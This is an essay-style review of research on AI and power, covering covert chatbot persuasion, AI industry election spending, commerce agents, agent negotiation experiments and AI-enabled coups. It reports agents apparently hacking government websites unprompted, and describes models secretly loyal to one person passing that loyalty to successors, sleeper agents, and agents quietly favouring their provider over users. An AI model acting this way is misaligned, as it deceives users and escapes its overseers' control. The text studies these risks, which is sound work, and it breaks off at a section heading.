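Conversations can also change what people do. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a persuasive chat made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The conversations that most increased support for a petition did not reliably produce the most signatures, so tests of opinion alone may predict political behaviour poorly.

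In both experiments, people had agreed to take part in research and discuss a topic that the researchers chose. Velez and colleagues instead tested what would happen if a company quietly altered a chatbot that people were using for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features, and had American voters use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

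Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views differ. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with hidden persuasion, too little to distinguish from no change, and by about 21 points with the open conversation.

The hidden version mostly failed because basic income rarely came up. It appeared in only about 3.4 per cent of the treated group's conversations, even though the researchers had chosen a topic with many openings and later added features to create more. Four in ten people never encountered it. Those who did changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. The treated users also rated the chatbot as more biased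 and were less inclined to keep using it. A company that tried this would risk losing customers for very little influence.

This is the strongest evidence against the fear that a provider could secretly change a population's views. It is weaker evidence about what a determined provider could do, since the researchers changed only the system prompt, covered one policy and stopped after eight weeks. A company could train a model to be more persuasive, or tilt its answers on many subjects, though the second approach would give auditors more to find. Both kinds of persuasion are limited because their effects fade. In a side experiment about social media, the effect fell from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.101 in three weeks. But a company whose model people consult every day can repeat its message, and in Lazar's evenly divided electorate a very small shift could decide the result.

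People might also invite persuasion by asking for advice, though so far they rarely do. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent included a request for a voting recommendation.

### From company wealth to political influence

AI companies and their owners can also spend money on politics directly. In the 2026 US midterm elections they did so mainly through super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (Molly White, 2026) used official filings to count $79 million of AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. About $50 million helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans.

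Other totals measure different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies and their leading figures, some of it to groups that don't disclose their donors. Rouhandeh's *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (2026) reports just over $29 million because it counts only direct spending by groups that promote the industry, leaving out those that want tighter regulation.

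People in the AI industry funded opposing political groups. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its rival Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that none of it be spent on elections.

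Leading the Future and Public First fought their biggest contest in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but Stan (2026) noted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that night. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concluded that the pro-AI groups had struggled to turn spending into victories.

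These results count against Campaign Legal Center's claim that industry money drowns out ordinary voters, though the claim is more plausible away from close races. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and that the largest network concentrated on safe seats in the autumn. White argues that donors who back near-certain winners are buying or rewarding loyalty. Election results cannot show whether that worked, because donors would benefit later, through the winners' votes on AI laws.

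Political spending may also give AI companies power by making lawmakers afraid to oppose them. White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) attributes much of the cryptocurrency industry's leverage in Congress to lawmakers' fear of its super PACs, and argues that its expensive defeats have weakened that leverage. AI companies could lose leverage in the same way. Two thirds of the $250 million in White's title came from cryptocurrency groups, so the total overstates what AI companies spent.

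### One application or the whole industry?

The AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the industry's current direction, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that people ask the wrong question when they judge AI products one at a time. It thinks ChatGPT's usefulness matters less than whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, given the company's links to Microsoft and the technology industry's business model.

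The institute argues that the companies with the most computing power, data and skilled staff benefit when everyone believes that progress requires ever larger models, and that their money also shapes academic research. In its account, the systems these companies build go mostly to employers, banks and government agencies, which gain power over the people they assess. The institute describes AI as "used on us, not by us", and argues that this is true whether or not the technology works.

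Some of its supporting claims now look weak. It claimed that no profitable uses of AI were in sight, yet businesses paid tens of billions of dollars for access to models that same year. Many people also choose to use ChatGPT, which fits poorly with the idea that powerful institutions impose AI on everyone else. But better technology does not refute the argument about power, because a bank and its competitors all have more reason to rely on a model that works well.

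Shared errors are the best reason to study the industry as a whole. An auditor could examine each of ten hiring models separately, find a small bias in each and pass them all, without discovering that they reject the same people. Kim and colleagues note that New York City already requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but that researchers have rarely examined how the errors of different models overlap. Studying single products has its own advantage, because their effects are easier to measure and trace. Bone and colleagues needed both approaches. They compared all ten models to see who was shut out, and analyzed one model family to find the stage of training that had made older applicants less likely to get an interview.

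## What changes when AI systems can act on their own?

When Velez and colleagues hid a political instruction in a chatbot, it barely changed anyone's views, partly because the chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up and then persuade the user. An AI agent can affect people without doing either. If someone tells an agent to buy a washing machine, and it picks one whose maker pays the agent's provider a commission, the maker gets the money without the agent having to change the buyer's mind.

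Until recently, most agents were too unreliable for such errands. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) dates the change to late 2025 and argues that the main obstacle is now getting websites to let agents in. Some of the most influential writing about agents and power predates that change, so it consists largely of predictions about products that barely existed at the time.

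Agents can create three problems. An agent's provider can use it to influence the user, the user can use it to gain an advantage over someone else, and the agent can do things that nobody told it to do. Researchers have run many experiments in which agents bargain with each other, but there is much less evidence about agents that favour their provider over their user.

### From prediction to intervention

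Many people know that companies track them online and no longer mind. Kapoor and colleagues argue that tracking harms people mainly because it lets companies intervene in their behaviour, against their interests. For example, a record of what someone buys after midnight matters only once a company uses it to decide what to offer that person at one in the morning.

So far these interventions have mostly been weak. A recommendation system uses patterns across billions of users to predict what each person will click. Very few people click on any given targeted advertisement. The system can still shift a population's behaviour slightly, but it usually does not seriously harm any one person.

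An agent could do more than an advertiser because it knows its user well and can act on that knowledge. It might read the user's email, keep their calendar and remember years of conversations, until it knew them about as well as a close friend does. With the user's card details, it could also make purchases itself, without waiting for them to click on an ad.

The company that controls an AI agent could steer its user's choices. People who dislike a platform's suggestions can now do their own research, and a guest who enjoyed an Airbnb flat can arrange the next visit directly with the owner. People who hand everyday purchases to an agent will do less of this, which makes it easier for the company to favour its own products, or those of sellers who buy advertisements or share revenue with it. The same applies to news, since an agent that browses the web for its user selects the articles and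 how to summarise them.

Switching to another company's agent would also become harder, as it already does with assistants that remember their users' history. A user could perhaps export a list of past orders, but it is less clear how to export everything an agent has inferred from those orders. A company could make switching harder still by designing its agent to work best with the company's other agents.

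Finally, the company could block conduct it dislikes before it happens. eBay already detects and prohibits attempts by buyers and sellers to swap contact details on its site. An agent could decline to pass the details on. Providers train models to refuse to help with crimes, and the same training could make an agent refuse to help its user avoid a platform's fees. Skilled people can often get around such refusals, but most users can't. If an agent won't break a rule that its user thinks is unfair, the user loses the chance to break it and argue about it afterwards.

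Kapoor and colleagues show that companies would have the means and the motive to do all this, but not that they will. However, as with a chatbot's hidden rules, customers can punish only what they notice, and someone who overpays by a few pounds would notice only if they knew what a different agent would have paid.

### One purchase, two agents

Kapoor and colleagues contrast platform agents with agent advocates. A platform company controls a platform agent and designs it to serve the company's own interests, while an agent advocate is controlled by the user and serves only the user's interests.

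Suppose Alice's washing machine breaks and she asks her agent to buy another for up to £500. If she uses a platform agent, it has access to messages showing that she has two small children and past orders showing that she usually accepts the first suggestion. It searches the platform's marketplace and finds a decent machine for £470, whose seller pays the platform a 10 per cent commission. A shop across town sells a similar one for £410 but pays no commission. The agent buys the £470 machine and truthfully tells Alice that it has good reviews and will arrive tomorrow.

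Alice is happy with the purchase, and nothing about it would make her suspicious. But she has paid £60 more than she needed to, and the platform has made £47. If the machine is faulty, the same agent may handle her complaint, on behalf of a company that earns money from the seller.

An agent advocate could know just as much about Alice, but it would keep the information on her own device or in an encrypted private cloud. It would search beyond a single marketplace, find the shop across town and not tell the seller that she needs a machine urgently. The shop might have its own agent, so each side would have a representative instead of relying on a go-between that profits from the sale. The advocate would still need a search service to find sellers, but it could check that service's results against others and switch services more readily than Alice would.

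Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several problems with this happier version. They expect that, for some time, most people's own devices won't be powerful enough to run the models that advocates need, so Alice would have to rent computing power and rely on a model that somebody else built. The advocate's developer could start taking commissions later. Even a sincere developer doesn't know how to guarantee that an agent will be loyal. Alice might also prefer the platform agent because it is convenient, and consider £60 a fair price for not having to shop around.

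Many real agents will probably fall somewhere between the two. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, point out that an agent may reflect the aims of its developer, a platform or advertisers as well as those of its user. They call these other parties "shadow principals" (a principal is the person an agent acts for). The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* similarly distinguishes "bowling-shoe" agents, which people borrow from the business they are visiting, from agents they bring with them. Some lawyers want to impose a duty of loyalty on both.

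*When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites research that found systematic biases in what shopping agents buy. Such a bias can move money from one seller to another even if nobody intended it, and it would affect every customer who used the same agent, much as the age bias in hiring models affects every employer that uses them. The research does not show that a provider has sold its agent's preferences to the highest bidder. Kapoor and colleagues can point to research on existing platforms, which already favour certain sellers, including themselves. It is therefore reasonable to expect agents to steer purchases too, though nobody has yet measured how common this is.

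### Could agents free people from platforms?

Pattison and colleagues argue that agents might also weaken the companies that dominate the internet. Two of them, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar, also wrote *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, so the hopes and the fears come partly from the same people. According to Pattison and colleagues, much of the web has turned into closed platforms over the past twenty years, which watch their users and take a cut. An agent can move between these platforms to compare prices, cancel subscriptions, dispute unfair charges and negotiate terms, which rich people have long paid lawyers, brokers and personal assistants to do.

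An agent could also make a large social network easier to leave. Kapoor and colleagues imagine an agent that combines several networks into a single feed, or runs a group chat among people who use different messaging services. Agents might discover that thousands of customers share a grievance and organise a joint complaint, which few people have time to do themselves. Pattison and colleagues accept that an agent that selects its user's news has a worrying amount of influence, but they think it should be compared with the feeds people use now, which platforms design to hold users' attention.

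Economists tend to describe the benefit as a fall in transaction costs, the time and trouble of finding someone to deal with and agreeing on terms. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy cites finding a builder, comparing insurance policies and negotiating a lease, which many people don't do properly because it takes too long. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, also discuss these savings but say the net effect on people's welfare remains an empirical question.

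Platforms have good reason to resist AI agents. In *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the platforms' role as gatekeepers. A gatekeeper such as Google or Amazon decides what people see on their way to other companies' products, and it alone holds the records of what they did. It makes money from both by selling prominent positions to advertisers. Google's advertising revenue, which was $264 billion in 2024, depends on people looking at pages with advertisements. An agent that fetches the answer without showing people the page threatens that income.

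Lin and colleagues doubt that platforms' obvious defences will be enough. A platform can offer its own agent, but Amazon's can only shop and Uber's can only book rides, while a traveller wants one agent to check the flight, confirm the hotel and then order the car. A platform can also charge for access to its data, which works against agents that use the formal channels for exchanging data between programs, but not against agents that use a website as a person would, by clicking and scrolling. Lin and colleagues therefore predict that platforms will try to obstruct agents more actively, though they stress that they are not recommending this.

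Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times already restrict automated access in their terms of service, and X's head of product threatened to ban users who tried it. Amazon has also taken the AI company Perplexity to court. According to Pattison and colleagues, platforms often block agents or degrade their access in secret. A user may then think the agent works poorly when the website has sabotaged it. The paper proposes a strong presumption that a person's agent may do for them whatever they are entitled to do on a website.

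Website owners also have legitimate complaints. Some early AI agents ignored the instructions that owners publish for automated visitors, and owners reported huge increases in traffic. Owners also find it hard to distinguish a customer's agent from a program that copies everything it can find, especially when developers disguise their agents to avoid blocks. A newspaper funded by advertising earns little when an agent reads its articles on someone's behalf.

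If agents do win out over the old platforms, the companies that run them may become the next gatekeepers. Lin and colleagues expect those companies to collect, filter and rank what each user sees, and sellers to pay them instead of the platforms for a good position. Alice's agent might free her from Amazon but leave her dependent on OpenAI. She would still be better off if she could easily switch agents, so lock-in is central to the argument. The division between agents and platforms may not last, since Google already has a stake in both through Gemini and its search engine.

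### Who has the better agent?

An AI agent that serves its user perfectly can still make other people worse off. For example, a landlord's agent might be very good at keeping tenants' deposits. Whether the tenants can respond depends partly on what agents they have. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for disparities in power and outcomes that may arise from unequal access to agents, or from differences in their quality and number.

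Availability means whether someone can use an agent at all. The law might forbid it, the provider might not offer it in the user's country, it might cost too much, or it might not work in the user's language. Access to a model is not enough, because an agent also needs software that connects it to other systems.

An agent's quality covers its reasoning ability, speed, reliability, access to outside tools and disposition. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and access to tools to matter most. For example, a clever agent that cannot log in to a bank can only give advice about banking. The value of a disposition depends on the task, since an aggressive agent might do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service.

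The number of agents matters because several can work on a task at the same time. A landlord with a thousand flats could have agents dispute every deposit. Few landlords would have the patience to do this themselves, but agents make it easy. More agents do not always produce better results, because near-identical agents tend to repeat each other's work. A small group of less capable agents with different strengths can sometimes outperform a single better one.

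Sharp and colleagues think these differences go beyond earlier digital divides. A slow computer in 2005 put its owner at a disadvantage, but agents also negotiate and bid against each other directly, so a better agent on one side can mean a worse deal for the other. Running many agents is also more like employing a workforce than owning a good tool. People with the fewest alternatives may come to rely on agents most, and would suffer most from a poor agent or an interruption in service.

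The paper avoids predicting that inequality will grow. Agents could fill in forms and claim benefits for people who currently give up halfway, and they could flag deceptive prices. ChatGPT spread quickly in low- and middle-income countries, partly because people can use it in ordinary language. Several studies have found that AI tools help inexperienced workers most. Sharp and colleagues doubt this will continue once agents run whole processes, since there may then be no inexperienced worker left to help. They expect many people to have a basic agent, but the most valuable uses to remain unequally distributed.

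### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the effect of unequal agents with real people and belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each employee received an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. One agent bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

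Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The participants did not know this. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, so nobody lost money because of a weaker agent.

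People with Opus agents made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku agents. When Anthropic compared items that sold at least twice across the four markets, Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. Those differences are substantial given that the median price was $12 and the average about $20. In one case, a broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

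Anthropic also reports that items cost $24.18 on average when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, and $18.63 when both sides had Opus. That 30 per cent gap is less reliable than it looks. A blog post by dgallitelli gives the averages for all four pairings:

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Average price | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | $18.63 | 115 |
| Opus | Haiku | $24.18 | 93 |
| Haiku | Opus | $18.84 | 104 |
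| Haiku | Haiku | $19.69 | 52 |

In these figures, Haiku sellers got slightly more from Opus buyers than Opus sellers did, though they should have done worst in that pairing if the stronger agent always won. This is most likely because the four groups contain different goods, which distorts the averages. Comparing prices for the same item, as Anthropic did for its other estimates, avoids this problem.

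The participants barely noticed any of it. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Afterward, Anthropic asked them to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. If all 28 had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would have occurred about a third of the time.

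This is a problem for anyone who expects the makers of bad agents to lose customers through competition, because people can leave a bad agent only if they can recognise one. The participants may also not have cared much about a few dollars, especially when the seller was a colleague. One participant had told his agent that he wanted people to think of him as nice and "not a haggler".

The experiment was small, and Anthropic employees are unlikely to be typical customers. They were trading with colleagues, using money from their employer, and no company was trying to exploit them. Anthropic also makes both models, so the results cannot show how its agents would perform against a rival's. Still, because the models were randomly assigned, it is hard to explain the price differences by anything other than the difference between the models.

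### Better models or better instructions?

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. When the seller had a strong model, buyers with weak models paid 1 to 2 per cent more than a buyer with the same strong model. Sellers with weak models lost more, receiving 7 to 14 per cent less from a buyer with a strong model than a seller with a strong model would have. These percentages are of the price, so the effect on profit could be much larger. If a seller's goods cost £80, cutting the price from £100 to £86 reduces profit from £20 to £6.

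The seller's choice of model also mattered more than the buyer's. When the buyer used GPT-3.5, the weakest negotiator overall, changing the seller's model altered the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points. When the seller used GPT-3.5, changing the buyer's model altered it by only 2.6 points. If this holds in real shops, a customer who pays for a better agent may gain little, while a retailer that does the same may gain a lot.

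Some buyer agents harmed their own users even when the seller did little to cause it. GPT-3.5 went over its user's budget in about 6 per cent of cases and a small Qwen model in about 12 per cent, compared with less than 3 per cent for the strongest models. Many buyer agents revealed their budget despite instructions to do so only when necessary, and sellers then raised the price, sometimes above the retail price. Agents with generous budgets also bargained less, so richer users would not always get the better deal.

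All of these models are now old. The researchers also relied on a model to estimate wholesale costs. They deliberately avoided refining the agents' instructions, which other experiments suggest can be decisive.

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would negotiate the sale of a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the two sides had $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote instructions for both roles, could test them as often as they liked, and earned a larger bonus if their agents did well. Other participants negotiated over the same car directly with each other.

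Results varied at least as much when AI agents haggled for people as when people haggled for themselves. Users' characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17 per cent of the variation. Nobody had told the agents about their users, so these differences must have come through in what people wrote. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to do what you want "machine fluency", and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality. Better models made little difference.

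In Project Deal, Anthropic employees who asked their AI agents to bargain aggressively did not pay less or sell more. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. The choice of model mattered much more than the instruction to bargain aggressively.

Differences between the two studies could explain why their results seem to conflict. Anthropic's employees gave their instructions in an interview of less than ten minutes, and the analysis compared aggressive instructions with the rest. Anthropic also compared its best model with its smallest, a gap that may be large enough to outweigh other factors. Imas and colleagues' participants wrote an entire strategy and could revise it after each test. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which reports on a large competition between agents, also found that instructions matter. The competition's winner combined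 ordinary preparation for a negotiation with techniques specific to AI.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested nine models in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts and compared the results with what perfectly rational bargainers would have agreed. A model's developer was a better predictor of its gains than its general capability was. Weak models sometimes accepted contracts that were certain to lose money. If general capability is a poor guide to bargaining, a small business cannot count on the model ranked highest for general capability to negotiate well.

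People may also feel pressure to give agents more freedom than they would like. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 participants in group negotiations preferred an AI that only advised them. Yet groups gained most when they had access to an AI that could negotiate for them. Someone who insists on approving every offer could lose out to people who don't. As people delegate more decisions, it matters more who controls their agents.

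### Agents that nobody told to act

Agents can also do things that neither their provider nor their user intended. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents accessed public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI said it had found no use of the commission's login details, access to private information or changes to its systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was reviewing how its agents had used the internet during training and evaluation, so the agents involved may not have been working for customers.

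On the same day, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported a more serious case in which agents apparently from OpenAI tried to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The rudimentary attempt failed, and the department found no sign of any effect on its website or databases. Transluce also found unwanted activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at sites in several states, though it could not clearly attribute all of this to OpenAI. OpenAI said it was reviewing the report.

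No one has shown that these agents did lasting damage. More troubling, the incidents took place without OpenAI's knowledge, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026), and Altman admitted the company had been slower to disclose such incidents than it would have liked. Transluce had found some of the evidence on the open web and told OpenAI about it.

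This does not fit neatly with the idea that whoever controls an agent uses it to gain power. OpenAI gained nothing obvious from the visits, and could hardly have been steering agents whose behaviour surprised it. But it did decide whether its agents could reach the internet during training and how closely to watch them, and the government agencies had no say in either decision. An organisation with fewer resources than a federal department would depend even more on the company, or on luck, to find out what had happened.

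Kapoor and colleagues propose that agents carry credentials identifying the person or company responsible for them. If the agents had presented such credentials, the activity that Transluce could not attribute would have been easier to trace. But the credentials would not have helped OpenAI foresee what its agents would do. That limitation would matter far more if governments used agents to replace officials or soldiers.

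## Could AI let a few people rule without the cooperation of the rest?

Even dictators have needed soldiers to hold the capital, officials to collect taxes, and workers to produce what is taxed, and all of these people can refuse. Troops may decline to fire on a crowd, and a civil servant who dislikes an order can take months to carry it out. People who fear that AI will concentrate power to an extreme degree assume that a ruler with AI agents to do this work would no longer have to worry about refusals.

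*Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains why refusals matter so much in a coup. Scholars often model a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer wants to be on the winning side and so tries to guess what the others will do. The plotters must convince enough officers that everyone else is joining. Democracies make this difficult because people agree on who the legitimate government is, many bodies can block a decision, and soldiers have professional norms against taking part. These protections depend on the plotters needing many people.

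A rough calculation shows how much harder it is to keep a plot secret when more people are involved. Suppose each person has a 2 per cent chance of alerting the authorities, whatever the others do. A plot of 10 people stays secret about 82 per cent of the time, a plot of 100 about 13 per cent of the time, and a plot of 500 about once in 24,000 attempts. If AI agents that would never alert the authorities replaced 490 of those 500 people, the plot would again have about an 82 per cent chance of staying secret.

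AI agents might not all stay silent. But while people decide separately whether to obey an illegal order, copies of one model will probably nearly all obey it or nearly all refuse. An army of copies could therefore be much harder or much easier to misuse than a human army, depending on how developers trained the model.

Power today is unequal but nowhere near this extreme. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that over two billion people live in electoral democracies. No country earns more than about a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

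### A coup without many conspirators

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could suddenly and illegitimately seize state power by relying on AI in place of human supporters. Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely to attempt such a coup, and thinks they could succeed even in an established democracy.

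The argument assumes robots that can replace soldiers and AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computer networks. Forethought acknowledged that the AI of April 2025 fell far short of this. AI has since come closest to that level in hacking. Cotra (2026) observed in *Could a company overpower nations?* that by June 2026 AI could find so many weaknesses in important software that developers needed AI to repair them fast enough.

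The simplest route for a leader would be to staff an institution with AI that is loyal to him alone. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots would then obey some of his illegal orders. To prevent this, people would have had to object years earlier, during the debate over the robots' technical specifications.

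Even without robots, the leader might keep power by using loyal AI in government offices to watch opponents, censor the press and produce propaganda until elections no longer threatened him. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work. He could eventually discard even the people who had helped him, whereas no dictator has been able to dismiss his whole army and civil service.

Hidden loyalties in AI could let someone who does not yet hold public office take power. The head of an AI company might replace most employees with obedient AI, then order it to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would help build its successor and pass on the loyalty. Eventually the armed forces might buy a descendant, test it and find nothing wrong. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. These experiments show that a developer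 can deliberately hide a goal in a model, but not that the goal would survive several generations of models and a military's own inspections.

The third danger is that only a few people have access to the most capable AI. An executive could restrict the best model to a small group, perhaps for legitimate security reasons. The group could then use it to develop weapons without human engineers who might warn the press, or to hack the state's drones and take control of them. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. The model could also help a politician find gaps in a constitution. Restricted access would also make hidden loyalties harder to detect, because the auditors would have weaker tools than the people they were checking.

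Cotra, who writes about AI risk, explains how one company might get that far ahead. The leading companies have stayed within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. But if AI took over AI research and made it ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The police and the military might then have to rely on the leading company's AI to protect them from it.

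None of this requires the AI to disobey anyone. In *AI-enabled coups*, a shorter post about their work, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) compare such a coup with the more familiar fear that AI will seize power for itself. Both scenarios begin with people developing superhuman AI, but in the familiar one the AI has its own goals, while in a coup a small group controls it. Alignment, which means making an AI system reliably do what its operators intend, would prevent AI from seizing power for itself but might make an AI-enabled coup easier.

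### A slow loss of influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without anyone plotting it. They argue that these institutions mostly serve people because they depend on people. Votes and boycotts help too, but they think this dependence matters more than we realise, since we have never seen what happens without it.

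In their example, farmers, drivers and baristas supply a cup of coffee because a customer will pay for it, and she can pay because she also does useful work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national income, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. If AI did most of the work, wages would disappear. Unless governments redistributed the profits, fewer companies would have a reason to supply what the customer wanted.

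Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments may beat one whose managers must approve every decision. Companies can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay taxes on wages and must follow safety rules for human staff, but few such taxes or rules apply to AI. Young people may then stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, leaving employers with little choice but to use AI.

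Losses in the economy then spread to politics and culture. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which helps them win laws that let them replace more. A state that collects most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens content, and it could use AI to influence what they read and believe, making it harder for them to organise. People would then find it harder to protect their wages through politics. Meanwhile, AI increasingly supplies their art and even their companionship.

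Oil-rich countries offer a partial comparison, which the LessWrong essay *Extreme power concentration* also draws. Their governments can fund themselves from oil instead of taxing incomes, and many have poor political records. But an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, so a state run largely by AI would have even less reason to listen to its people.

People could become much richer while this happened. If human incomes doubled while the economy grew tenfold, people's share of the economy would fall to a fifth of what it had been. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment would be worse, because AI companies or AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until many people could no longer afford necessities. They think this could end in human extinction.

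This process could end with much of the power held by AI systems that no person effectively controls, rather than by a few people. Kulveit and colleagues stress this possibility because others have mostly worried about small groups of humans. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar described an outcome between these two. Elections would continue, but a handful of people would shape everyone else's information and beliefs, and so would in practice control the political decisions that mattered.

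*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This is a strong assumption, because workers who lose their jobs to AI can still vote, at least early on, and Americans voted against local data centres in November 2026 while they still had influence. Kulveit and colleagues reply that firms and institutions that hold back will lose to those that don't. This seems convincing for a single company, but less so for a large country that can regulate its whole market.

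The theory is also hard to test early on, because the growth, new technology and apparent prosperity it predicts at first are what most people would expect if AI were simply a useful invention. A lasting fall in workers' share of income would be better evidence for it, especially if governments did little to replace the lost wages.

### What a 23 per cent chance means

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a LessWrong post also published in Forethought's newsletter, gives the most detailed of the recent estimates. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. This assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and that developers solve alignment.

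The post divides the danger into routes, gives each a probability and adds them up. Most of the total comes from routes involving presidents, prime ministers or dictators. The two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democratic countries in AI and a democracy's leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes led only by the head of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total. Their probability is low mainly because the government can see the company growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

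These numbers are mostly judgement. They combine the author's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The author gives wide ranges.

Breaking a guess into parts can expose a weak step, but the result is still a guess. If a route needs four things to happen, and each has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the route has about a 6 per cent chance. At 60 per cent each, the chance is about 13 per cent, and at 40 per cent it is under 3. Few people could say whether the chance that a future army trusts its robots is 40 per cent or 60, yet using 60 instead of 40 for all four steps makes the result about five times as high.

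The size of this danger also depends on how likely the two conditions are. Someone who saw a 50 per cent chance of both being met would put the danger at about 12 per cent, and would still have to consider what happens if they aren't both met. If alignment fails, the would-be rulers may lose control of their own AI.

*Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, another LessWrong post, relies on a simulation that draws on forecasts of automation, including an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that existing technology could automate 57 per cent of American working hours. The author is less sure how soon robots will take over manual work, so uses a range instead of a single estimate. A simulation makes such assumptions easier to inspect, but its results still depend on them.

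The ranking of routes in nonplus's post is more useful than the total. If governments can usually restrain companies, as the post assumes, the people to worry about most are those who already command an army. A 2026 dispute tested how a government and an AI company behave when they disagree about the limits.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

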